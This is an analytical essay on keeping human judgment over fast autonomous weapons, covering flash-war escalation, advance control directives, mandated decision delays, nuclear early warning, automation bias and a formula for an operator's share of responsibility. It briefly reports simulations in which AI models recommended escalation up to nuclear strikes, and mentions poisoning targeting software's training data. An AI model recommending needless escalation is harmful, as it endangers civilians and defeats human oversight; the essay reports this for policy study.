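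Whether an exchange between automated weapons grows depends on how many new attacks each attack provokes. If the average is 1.5 and each round takes ten seconds, one mistaken shot leads to about 130 attacks in the twelfth round, two minutes later. If the average is 0.5, the exchange dies out almost at once. Real forces would run out of weapons, which would limit the growth. But two minutes gives an officer little time to notice the fighting, find out that it began with an error and reach someone who can call it off.

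In this simple model, two ships with guns that shoot only at incoming missiles cannot start a spiral between them, because the guns destroy an attack without launching a new one. The danger comes from automatic retaliation, or from a defensive system that mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile and gives the other side a reason to retaliate.

The evidence that a flash war would happen is weak and rests mainly on an analogy with the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and amplified a fall in share prices. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) puts the loss at a trillion dollars over about 36 minutes, and points out that war has no overarching authority to enforce a failsafe. This would make a flash war harder to stop than a crash, but no more likely to start. Trading programs react to one another all day through a shared price, while most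 weapons never encounter an enemy system programmed to respond to them.

Other works add little evidence on this question. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders show toughness by programming their drones to respond ever more strictly, until one border violation triggers the next and a world war follows. It sensibly notes that leaders who want to loosen the rules may look weak at home. The scenario illustrates how escalation could happen, but it isn't evidence that it would. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites simulations in which AI models recommended more aggressive actions than human strategists did, up to nuclear strikes. Those models were giving advice in a planning exercise, so the result reflects their judgment and provides little evidence about the speed of weapons.

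Speed might also lead people to escalate a conflict, even if no machine malfunctions. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) argues that leaders who fear losing a very fast conventional war may turn to nuclear weapons sooner. But it allows that autonomous systems could instead give leaders more time.

### Deciding beforehand

When an engagement will be too fast for people to judge what to do, they can decide beforehand how the weapon should act. In 1993, Ousborne recommended that operators manage their weapons through "preestablished doctrine" instead of trying to react in real time. The US Navy does something similar with Aegis. According to Feldman and colleagues, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission before each deployment and prepares packages of automatic behaviour that the captain can activate. Feldman and colleagues compare fast combat to a fight between two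 martial artists, who have no time to invent a move and must rely on trained reflexes.

In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who heads a defence technology company, extend the idea from defence to attack. In their example, a commander permits an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour. The commander sets the area, the rules of engagement, the features of a permitted target, how confident the software must be and when the system must abort. The system records every action. Wesley and Poynton question what a further click of approval would add if the operator has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to respond, and they think it may become a ritual.

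They note that H.R. 9729, a bill before the US House of Representatives, already exempts missile defence, and infer that the dispute is really about which missions need real-time approval. They would apply the strictest requirements for direct human review to weapons that operate in populated areas or select human targets, and would ban weapons whose actions nobody can predict or reconstruct.

One argument for delegating authority to machines is that they may identify targets better than soldiers do. John Murray, a retired general, recalled that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle after he or she correctly sorted 80 percent of vehicle flash cards into friend and foe, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. The difference is large, but it comes from tests, and even a system with a high score can pick many wrong targets when real ones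 are rare. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and only 10 are enemy tanks. A system that is right 98.8 percent of the time about both kinds will find nearly all the tanks but also mislabel about 12 other vehicles, so more than half of the vehicles it marks for attack will be wrong. A gunner with 80 percent accuracy would mislabel about 198.

A commander can reduce such errors by requiring more confidence before the weapon fires, though it will then miss more tanks. But Devitt points out that a program's confidence measures how well an object fits the program's model, which may not match the world. In her example, a sensor identifies a truck with 95 percent confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Limits on place and time are more dependable in this respect, because a commander can check a boundary on a map.

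### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders decide before a mission what a weapon may do while nobody can intervene, and record the decision in a formal document she calls an advance control directive. She models it on the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding. Patients make these decisions while they can think clearly, and doctors follow them later, when the patients can no longer take part.

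The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a pace people can follow. For a fast system, such as an automatic cyber defence, they would slow the simulation down and work through each decision. For an undersea drone that does almost nothing for weeks, they would speed it up so people stay attentive.

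The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would separate the functions for which the manufacturer is responsible from the behaviour the commander has authorised. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records investigators would need. Devitt suggests that the commander who signs the directive must know the system intimately, while more senior commanders must understand its main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

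Doctors give less weight to a patient's directive if the patient did not understand the treatment. Similarly, Devitt holds that a commander who signs after receiving only part of the relevant information cannot be fully responsible for the result. Responsibility would presumably shift towards whoever withheld the rest. This seems the most useful part of the comparison because it gives investigators a reason to examine what the commander knew when signing.

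Devitt admits that much of the medical evidence indicates that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses take unexpected turns and patients' choices depend on details that no one foresaw when the form was written. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people are able to plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. She leaves open whether any particular autonomous weapon is justified and claims only that a justified one should have a directive.

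The comparison is also weak because a patient accepts a risk to their own body, while a commander accepts a risk mostly to other people. Devitt answers that commanders also risk legal punishment and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they do not mean that civilians in the area have consented.

### When the facts change

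Any decision made beforehand can go out of date. Gisel objects that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone activates a weapon but before it fires. The law then protects that person, and the weapon may be unable to detect the change. A civilian may also drive into an area that was empty when the commander chose it.

Giving the weapon permission for a shorter time reduces this danger. Suppose that civilian cars arrive on a road at random, one every two hours on average. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/2), which is 39 percent for Wesley and Poynton's hour and 4 percent for five minutes. The commander can reduce the risk by activating the weapon later, or by dividing the hour into short periods and checking the road again before each one.

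A ship's gun may stay in automatic mode for hours, so a time limit does little to restrict it. But when the gun is used against missiles, it carries no risk of attacking a crew that is trying to surrender. Limiting a weapon to tanks does not remove that risk, because tanks have crews.

Another reply is to let people abort the attack, as Wesley and Poynton recommend. This works if someone is watching, recognises the surrender and can still contact the weapon, which an enemy can prevent by jamming the radio. Devitt would have the weapon compare what it senses with the situations in its directive. The directive could then require it to stop whenever the two differ too much. That helps with changes a sensor can measure, such as extra vehicles on a road. It helps less when a wounded soldier produces much the same sensor readings as one taking cover.

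Human soldiers also miss surrenders, and nobody can recall a shell in flight. But a shell lands within a minute or so of a person's decision to fire, while the weapon in Wesley and Poynton's example may choose a tank 59 minutes after a person's last decision. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed British plan nearly led to disaster and commanders had to adapt. A weapon that must follow its directive can't adapt in this way, so the people who write the directive have to allow for changing circumstances in advance.

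A commander might have an excuse for what a weapon does in a situation nobody could have foreseen, but that excuse would not cover surrender, which happens in most wars. A commander who sends a weapon to hunt crewed tanks for an hour can foresee that a crew may try to surrender, even without knowing which crew or when.

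## Can a system be slowed so that people understand it?

Orders that a commander gives in advance can go out of date before the weapon acts. When no incoming missile forces an immediate response, an armed force can instead make the weapon wait for a person. Engineers can build the delay into the software, or commanders can require it by procedure. The delay is meant to give someone a real chance to catch a mistake, which takes evidence as well as time.

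### Ways to make a machine wait

Under a minimum decision window, the software may not start an engagement until a fixed time after it proposes the target. This protects the operator from superiors who want an instant answer, but it does not limit workload. If the minimum is five seconds and twelve proposals appear at once, all twelve windows run at the same time and the operator has less than half a second for each. Even with proposals arriving one at a time, one operator could approve 720 in an hour without breaking the rule.

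Staged approval splits one decision into several. An officer might first confirm that an object is a military vehicle and only later, after a separate look at the surroundings, approve the strike. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University propose a similar approach, with mandatory human checkpoints at defined "escalation thresholds" and enforced reviews of systems that act under supervision. The stages add little if each one shows the officer a conclusion from the same software. The last stage can also become a formality, because refusing is awkward once the aircraft is in the air.

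A second reviewer helps only if they work independently. If each reviewer overlooks one in five of the software's errors, two independent reviewers would together overlook one in twenty-five. But if the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, the pair still overlooks one in five, and two people have now approved each mistake. Two people who study the same blurred image will also tend to miss the same things.

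A cap on targets per hour limits reviewers' workload, provided the number of reviewers stays the same. If the commander sends one of two reviewers elsewhere, each proposal gets half as much attention under the same cap. Superiors can also get around a cap by counting a group of forty people as one target, or turn it into a quota that reviewers feel they have to fill.

Finally, an armed force can require a written reason for each approval. The operator must explain why the target is lawful, and investigators later have more evidence than a click. But an operator in a hurry can type "matches hostile profile" every time, which only repeats the software's output. A stricter rule would require one piece of evidence that did not come from the software. Requiring reasons only for refusals would push a tired operator towards approval.

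Amoroso and colleagues would slow the system at high-stakes decision points and have it flag when people are likely to rely on it too much. That seems better than a uniform pause, since people who sit through a hundred harmless prompts may stop reading them. All these measures leave records, which help investigators if the reviewer had a real choice. But if superiors left the reviewer no room to decide, the records can make the reviewer look responsible anyway.

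### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026) proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The group, which campaigns on AI policy in the United States, wants Congress to make this delay law.

The article opens with a naval intelligence officer whose screen shows, with 94 percent confidence, that a fast attack boat is closing on an aircraft carrier's group. She has time to read the score before she authorizes the strike, but not to ask whether the radio signal the software linked to the boat comes from it, or whether the software was trained on this type of hull from this angle.

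In five seconds, she could look at the boat's picture and course, and she might notice an obvious mistake, such as a boat heading away from the carrier. She would not have time to radio the boat and wait for an answer, consult a colleague or find out how the software was trained. Five seconds would also be too short for an officer who needs fifteen to rule out a friendly aircraft.

The figure comes mostly from research on drivers retaking control of automated cars, including a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, people with less than about three seconds could not gain even minimal awareness of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. The naval officer may well need longer than a driver, because she looks at a display of data that software has already interpreted, while a driver looks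 directly at the road.

The group's evidence against a much longer wait comes from research on telling friend from foe in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification markedly worse. The problem there was stale information, and a display that kept updating during the pause would avoid much of it. Only this second finding is military, and neither finding addresses whether a forced pause makes people better at rejecting a machine's bad advice.

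In a longer policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual modes, because the operator cannot understand a recommendation and override it in time. A five-second window falls inside that range. The group accepts that five seconds would not solve the problem and calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition". Operators would also need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it. Commanders could require a longer pause, for example where there are many civilians.

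Weapons that shoot down incoming munitions would be exempt. The group's examples are Trophy and Iron Fist, which defend vehicles against rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds, and systems that intercept rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The five seconds would apply by default to less urgent decisions to attack people or "platforms", such as ships and vehicles.

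The group's proposal is harder to apply to urgent attacks on crewed aircraft. The group cites Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defence system as proof that fast weapons can leave time for supervision. But it puts that time in the "low single-digit seconds", which may be shorter than the minimum it proposes.

Commanders could also waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress. They would presumably want the waiver most in urgent attacks, so the rule might seldom change what happens in those attacks, though it would change who has to justify them. The group wants a person to be removed from the decision only by deliberate choice, and investigators would know from a signed waiver whom to question first.

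The proposal is less clear about what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. The group says the five-second minimum would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, which implies that the operator must consent before the weapon fires. But it also describes the delay as a chance to intervene, and if the rule required only a delay, a weapon could wait five seconds and then fire without consent. A statute would have to specify whether the weapon may fire when the operator does not respond.

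### What extra time cannot reveal

An officer who sees only the label "hostile" and a confidence score will learn little more by studying them for an hour. If the same officer had thirty seconds with the raw video, they might see that the system has mistaken a tractor for a tank.

Some of the software's mistakes are easy for people to spot if they can see the object. Researchers have shown that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make image-recognition software report a speed limit sign, but a person looking at the sign would hardly be fooled. Faults caused by tampering with the training data can be much harder to detect. An enemy could use this method to make the software mistake certain civilian vehicles for military ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation explains that the software then does what it was trained to do with the corrupted data, and its output gives no warning.

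Machine-learning software derives its decision rules from examples, and even its designers may be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer. Giving the operator more time does not change this. The software may also give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar surroundings. The Pentagon's Maven software, which identifies objects in military imagery, had been trained on images from the American war in Afghanistan. It was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, and needed satellite images of Ukraine added to its training data. Looking longer at each result might have shown users that something was wrong, but not why or where the software would fail next.

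For this reason, the group also wants the military to examine software before buying it. Each product would come with a document that lists its training data and known gaps, the conditions its makers validated it in, its documented failures and the uses for which it is not certified. This lets people do part of the work of understanding the software before they have to act quickly. For example, an operator who has five seconds to make a decision on a snowy day can use them better if they already know that nobody has tested the software in snow.

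Even a full explanation of the software's output would not settle whether to attack. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (2025), Annett and Giordano point out that knowing which data weighed most heavily in a recommendation does not show whether the attack should happen.

### "Synthesized" command and control

Annett and Giordano have also proposed a way to keep control without stopping the machine. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense, they call the standard rule that a human must approve lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a person is asked for approval, the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person chooses among options it has narrowed. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive. They would instead translate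 the commander's intent into limits and priorities inside the software, a model they call SYNTHComm.

The article describes the model with mathematics from signal processing. A function A(*f*) represents the software's behaviour at each frequency *f*, which is roughly how often that kind of behaviour changes. Lasting matters, such as the commander's goals, have low frequencies, while quick reactions to local events have high ones. A weighting function W(*f*) strengthens or weakens each part, as an equalizer adjusts bass and treble, and the result, S(*f*), is what the system does. If W kept all of the low-frequency part and only a fifth of the high-frequency part, a drone would stick closely to its mission and react little to surprises.

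This is more of a metaphor than a working method so far. The article does not explain how to assign a frequency to a decision such as whether to attack a truck. Its text also defines S as the resulting behaviour, while a caption defines it as "supervisory constraints".

The categories in the article are mostly familiar. It mentions automatic, semi-autonomous, autonomous and "agentic" systems, and adds "near the loop" to the usual positions for a person who may be in or on the loop as circumstances require. The second part of *Losing the Loop* has a more detailed scale:

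| Level | What the AI does | The person's role | What the person or institution must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Keeps primary authority but relies on the AI | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory autonomy | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and can intervene | Set points for intervention and enforce reviews |
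| 4. Conditional autonomy | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Designs and authorizes beforehand | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action | Test before deployment and set limits in doctrine |

These categories do not cover pace. A level 4 weapon might take an hour or a fraction of a second to carry out an attack. "Frequency" describes how often behaviour changes, not how quickly an engagement ends.

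In the first part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano warn that faster operations leave people less time to reflect. They come closest to contrasting slow and fast systems in the 2025 essay on agentic databases, where they write that commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace of decisions, while systems optimized for speed may fall into cycles of action and reaction that people cannot follow. Annett and Giordano do not develop this warning into a classification of systems.

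Annett and Giordano's position on human approval is unclear. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they wanted immediate human evaluation and approval whenever a system designates or engages a target. They accepted that this would cause some delay and argued that people would use the delay to make better judgments. In April 2026 they still wanted mandatory checkpoints, but a month later they argued against halting the software at a crucial point to ask for human input. They may have dropped the requirement, or they may just think that final approval is not enough by itself.

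Annett and Giordano are more consistent in holding people accountable rather than machines. The September 2025 essay describes an "accountability chain" of designers, commanders and operators, with responsibility at every stage from configuration before the mission to analysis afterwards. The May 2026 article extends responsibility from individual decisions to the architecture that produces them, and command authority to the settings that govern the system. A commander could therefore be held responsible for a badly chosen limit even if no human considered the particular strike. But they do not say how to divide blame when the designer's code, the commander's settings and the operator's inattention all contributed. In *Losing the Loop*, they warn that spreading authority across these three groups makes it less clear who caused what.

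### Nuclear early warning

A mistaken response to a nuclear warning could kill millions of people, so even a few extra minutes to think would be very valuable. Missiles typically take less than 30 minutes to reach their targets. In that time, a state has to detect the launch, decide whether the warning is real, reach its leaders and let them choose a response. The main argument for using AI in early warning is that it would recognize an attack sooner and with fewer errors, leaving leaders more time.

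Amoroso and colleagues call this an illusion, because people may have to spend the time they save on checking the AI. They cannot infer from a high average accuracy that this warning is correct. The software may make strange errors that a person would not. If the model is opaque, people may also be unable to find out quickly why it raised the alarm.

Suppose AI cuts the time needed to recognize an attack from eight minutes to two. Leaders gain two minutes overall if checking the AI takes an extra four minutes, but lose one if it takes an extra seven.

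People could not safely skip checking its alarms even if the system were very accurate, because real attacks are so rare. Software that assessed the sky once a minute and raised a false alarm once in a million assessments would raise one about every two years. If a real attack came once a century, only about one alarm in fifty would be genuine.

Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) describes the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose job in 1983 was to alert the leadership if the data supported a nuclear launch. When the system falsely reported incoming missiles, he was able to judge that the alarm was wrong because his job called for technical insight as well as attention to the screen.

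However, people have to check warnings from any system, so only the extra checking that AI requires reduces the time it saves. That extra time may be small if an officer can quickly compare the AI's warning with a separate radar. The argument therefore casts doubt on the promised time saving, but it doesn't show that using AI would always take longer.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a White House rule that bars agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The rule does not give that person more time, and nobody can slow the missiles. Leaders can, however, choose not to respond before impact. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike can still retaliate afterwards, so part of the deadline comes from its own policy.

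### If the opponent does not wait

Slowing a weapon can be dangerous if the enemy's weapon does not slow down too. Military writers often describe combat as a contest to complete the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) faster than the enemy. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, a five-second minimum will put American forces at a disadvantage.

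How much the delay matters depends on the engagement. Let *q* be the probability that the pause lets the target escape or strike first, and *L* the harm if it does. Let *r* be the amount by which the pause reduces the probability of a wrongful attack, and *W* the harm of such an attack. The pause reduces expected harm if

*r* × *W* > *q* × *L*.

If a rocket launcher stays parked for ten minutes, a five-second wait hardly affects *q*, so even a small improvement in judgment justifies it. When two uncrewed drones meet, *q* may be large, but *L* may be only the cost of a drone. The objection is strongest when waiting puts people's lives at risk and the operator could learn little in that time. The case for a five-second minimum depends on *r*, which is the quantity we know least about.

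Americans for Responsible Innovation answers the objection about delay partly by pointing to its exemptions and waivers. It adds that American forces already deal with delays because data often reach the front late or the connection is poor. This second answer is weaker, since a force that already loses a few seconds to a bad connection may be less able to tolerate another five. The group's policy paper also cites Paul Scharre's argument that a person can often stay in the loop without much delay, because they only have to authorize the target, not steer the weapon.

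Slowing a system does not help if the enemy has jammed the radio, because nobody can use the pause to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls jamming the strongest operational case for removing the person, but also notes that people cannot then recall the weapon, which makes an error more dangerous. Limits on area, time and type of target would help more than a pause in these conditions.

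According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, commanders cannot field an autonomous system with confidence unless they can limit what it may do and against which targets, so these controls make it possible to use a fast system where the stakes are high. This is a good argument for firm limits, but such limits don't necessarily make a weapon pause before it fires.

Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding the strategic situation, and that human involvement will become more important as military AI spreads. He is concerned with judgments that inform strategy, which rarely have to be made in seconds. A military may need a fast interceptor to match an enemy's, but that does not justify rushing the decision to start a bombing campaign.

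## How much does a person who approves or supervises decide?

A rule that a person must approve each attack changes what a weapon does only if that person sometimes refuses. People who check a machine's advice sometimes accept it when they should refuse, and people who only watch a machine can lose the attention and skill they need to step in. Researchers have measured some of these effects, and two engineers in Tel Aviv have proposed a formula for the share of the outcome that the person determines.

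### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias can lead an operator to fire at a harmless object because the software flagged it, or to overlook a real threat because the software did not flag it. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn tested whether people rely on AI too much or too little. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries performed an identification task with help from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most. The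 results also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and whether the experimenters described the aid as highly competent.

If the same curve holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to a new system could lead them to trust it too much. But the experimenters did not assign participants different levels of AI knowledge, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways too.

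*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The military participants had a more accurate view of what AI can do and were less susceptible to automation bias. According to the paper, this is the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and training in AI and in decision-making generally should reduce the bias.

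This is encouraging, but it only compares two groups, so a commander can't use it to estimate how often a tired crew would accept a wrong target. The paper also notes that automation bias is only one of the risks of military decision-support systems, since senior officers' decisions about how to use a system can also cause harm. A reviewer whose superiors allow 20 seconds per target, as press accounts described in Gaza, might approve wrong targets even without automation bias.

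Automation bias may occur partly because people who share a task unconsciously leave some of the responsibility to their co-workers. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, explains that this "diffusion of responsibility" also occurs when the co-worker is a machine. Mary Cummings, an engineer who has studied how operators redirect missiles, was among those who warned in the 2000s that people who are less involved in a weapon system's actions may feel less responsible for them.

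### Watching a machine that rarely fails

When a machine is nearly always right, people become complacent and find it hard to stay alert for the rare failure. They also get less practice. A driver whose train runs automatically seldom drives by hand, and may do it badly when the automation fails. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. The name is confusing in a military setting, because an operator who is "on the loop", with full power to stop a weapon, may still have lost track of what it is doing.

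Supervisors can lose attention, awareness or skill, and each loss needs a different remedy. A lapse of attention may last a few seconds, and an alarm can end it, whereas lost skill takes months of practice to rebuild. Awareness takes an intermediate time to recover, because an operator who has stopped following events has to work out what is happening before deciding anything. If the operator has ten seconds to decide and spends six catching up, four remain for judging the target. Air-defence crews, such as those who operate Patriot, are especially exposed to these problems because they may wait through weeks of quiet for an engagement that lasts seconds.

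Inattention is also hard to detect from results. Suppose software makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 recommendations and an operator reviews 100 a day. A mistake then comes up about once every ten working days. An operator who approved everything without looking would be right 99.9 percent of the time and, on most days, would have the same record as a careful colleague. Commanders could tell the two apart by inserting false recommendations during exercises and counting how many each operator catches.

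The 1999 experiment on levels of automation suggested that the effect of greater human involvement depends on which part of the task people keep. For example, an operator who only presses an approval button may get no practice at identifying targets.

### A formula for the operator's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) start from the idea that a person adds nothing of their own if an observer who knows everything the machine measured and recommended can always predict what the combined system will do. The person determines everything if that knowledge does not help the observer at all.

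The model measures this with entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. The person's share is

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*).

The symbols mean the following:

- Resp(*Z*) is the person's share of causal responsibility for the action, from 0 to 1.
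- *Z* is the action that the system finally carries out, such as firing or holding fire.
- *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements of *m* features of the situation, such as an object's heat or speed.
- *Y*ₐ is the machine's analysis, which gives a probability to each possible situation.
- *Y*ₛ is the action the machine selects or recommends.
- H(*Z*) is the entropy of the action, or −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible action *z* and Σ means that the terms are added together.
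- The vertical bar means "given", so the numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once an observer knows all the machine's values.

The remaining uncertainty is the average entropy of the action given each possible machine output, weighted by how often that output occurs.

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or harmless "noise" and leaves the operator to engage or abort. The system always carries out the operator's choice, so the formula becomes

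Resp(*Z*) = H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*),

where *X* is the operator's choice and *Y* is the machine's classification, which here serves as its advice.

Take a machine that recommends firing half the time, and an operator who departs from its advice at random in 5 percent of cases, whichever way the advice goes. The operator also fires half the time, so H(*X*) is one bit. Once an observer knows the advice, the remaining uncertainty is

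−(0.05 × log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits,

and the operator's share is about 29 percent. Other rates of departure give these results:

| How often the operator departs from the advice | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of cases | 8% |
| 5% of cases | 29% |
| 20% of cases | 72% |
| 50% of cases (guessing) | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

The operator's share is larger than the rate of departure because the formula measures how hard the operator's choices are to predict, and a few random departures make them noticeably harder to predict. Many real operators can reject a proposal to fire but cannot fire when the machine advises against it. If such an operator rejects a random tenth of the proposals, departures still make up 5 percent of all cases, but the operator's share falls to about 24 percent.

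### What the share leaves out

The score measures how much an operator influences whether the weapon fires, not how well the operator judges. An operator who ignores the screen and decides by tossing a coin scores 100 percent. The score also does not establish blame, which depends on what the operator knew and could have done.

The formula also cannot distinguish good corrections from bad ones. Suppose the machine is wrong in 5 percent of cases, equally often in each direction. The formula gives a score of 29 percent both to an operator who overrules exactly those mistakes, leaving no errors, and to one who overrules the same number of correct recommendations, doubling the error rate to 10 percent.

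An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine advised, as in the last row of the table, would reverse every outcome but have a share of zero, because the advice would predict each choice perfectly. Few operators behave like this, but the case shows that the share measures only the influence an observer could not predict from the machine's output. The share is undefined for an operator who refuses every attack, because the formula divides by H(*X*), which is then zero.

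The model also requires an average over many decisions made under stable conditions. If the operator is learning or getting tired, the operator's share changes over time, and Douer and Meyer recommend caution or repeated calculation. Serious accidents are rare, so the necessary data are scarce. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), an early application of the model, covered only simple automation and one type of failure. It notes that many organisations have too few people in a particular role for a systematic survey.

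### What the model predicts for weapons

A weapon's designer cannot yet observe its operators, so Douer and Meyer also calculate what share a perfectly rational operator would have. They assume the operator knows how accurate the machine is and has some independent information, such as a camera image when the machine uses radar.

A number called *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures the accuracy of each. It is the number of standard deviations between the average reading from a target and the average reading from a harmless object. Someone who makes both kinds of error equally often is right about 69 percent of the time with a *d*′ of 1 and about 87 percent of the time with a *d*′ of 2.3.

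If the machine's *d*′ is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share drops below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero, because a rational operator makes fewer mistakes by mostly following the machine's advice. The operator's share is around 40 to 60 percent when the two are equally good, but 60 to 80 percent when they are equally bad, because the machine's advice is then hardly worth using.

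The operator's share also depends on whether the operator and the machine's engineers have the same priorities. Engineers who fear missing a threat may set the machine to flag anything suspicious. An operator who worries more about civilians then has to rely more on their own information. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the machine's *d*′ is three times the operator's. The operator's share is below 10 percent when the machine and operator have similar thresholds for calling something a target, and between 40 and 50 percent when their thresholds differ more than tenfold.

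The model assigns the same share to an operator in the loop and an operator on the loop if they have the same information and make the same choices, because in both cases the system does what the operator chooses. The model does not include time, so this holds only if the operator responds before the decision window closes.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". They expect future weapons to outperform people at distinguishing combatants from civilians, and worry that armed forces will keep operators only to satisfy a regulation. Such operators might lose motivation, or interfere too much to feel useful.

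The conclusion is persuasive for an operator who sees only the machine's label and so can add no information. It is weaker where people understand the surroundings better than the software does. The model takes the accuracy of the operator and the machine as inputs, so it is not evidence that machines will be better at identifying combatants. The formula also counts every departure from the machine's advice equally, so an operator with a small average share may still be valuable if their few refusals prevent the worst mistakes.

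### Tests with students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students played factory inspectors and decided whether each rectangle on a screen was an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of the item.

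The experimenters made the task harder for half of the students by increasing the overlap between the lengths of intact and defective items. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate machine and 100 with a less accurate one, and received feedback after every trial. The first 50 trials with each machine were for learning. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting an intact item.

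| Accuracy of the person alone | Accuracy of the machine | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The measured shares generally rose and fell as the model predicted. The large exception is the second row, where students did the harder task with the accurate machine. They should have followed it almost all the time, but they overestimated their own ability and overruled it far too often. They would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

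These students showed the opposite of automation bias. Their task may partly explain this, since they could see each rectangle for themselves and had up to 30 seconds to examine it. An officer with an unfamiliar radar picture and a few seconds to decide might rely on the machine much more. The result still shows why giving a person a larger share of the decision is not always an improvement.

In the second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two machines that had the same *d*′ of 2.3. The first had a threshold that suited the students' scoring. The second flagged almost every defective item but also 65 percent of the intact ones, so about half of its red lights were false alarms. The model predicted that the students' share would be 12 percent with the first machine and 73 percent with the second. The measured shares were 43 and 85 percent. The students again relied too little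 on the well-matched machine, but they correctly did more of the work themselves when the threshold didn't suit their scoring.

### How responsible people feel

After using each machine, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, students with the harder task rated themselves 2.5 on average with the accurate machine and 4.3 with the less accurate one. Those with the easier task rated themselves 3.9 and 4.9. Across the six combinations of person and machine in both experiments, the average ratings correlated closely with the measured shares (0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

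That figure comes from only six averages, so it does not show that each student judged their own contribution accurately. Douer and Meyer also found that the ratings depended more on how good the students thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. A soldier who has heard that a system is excellent might therefore feel less responsible, even if they often overrule it.

The questions were mostly about reliance, such as whether the student had trusted the machine's indications more than their own abilities. No one was hurt when a student accepted a defective item. People who help to kill a civilian may feel responsible in a way these ratings do not measure, even if they only agreed with a machine.

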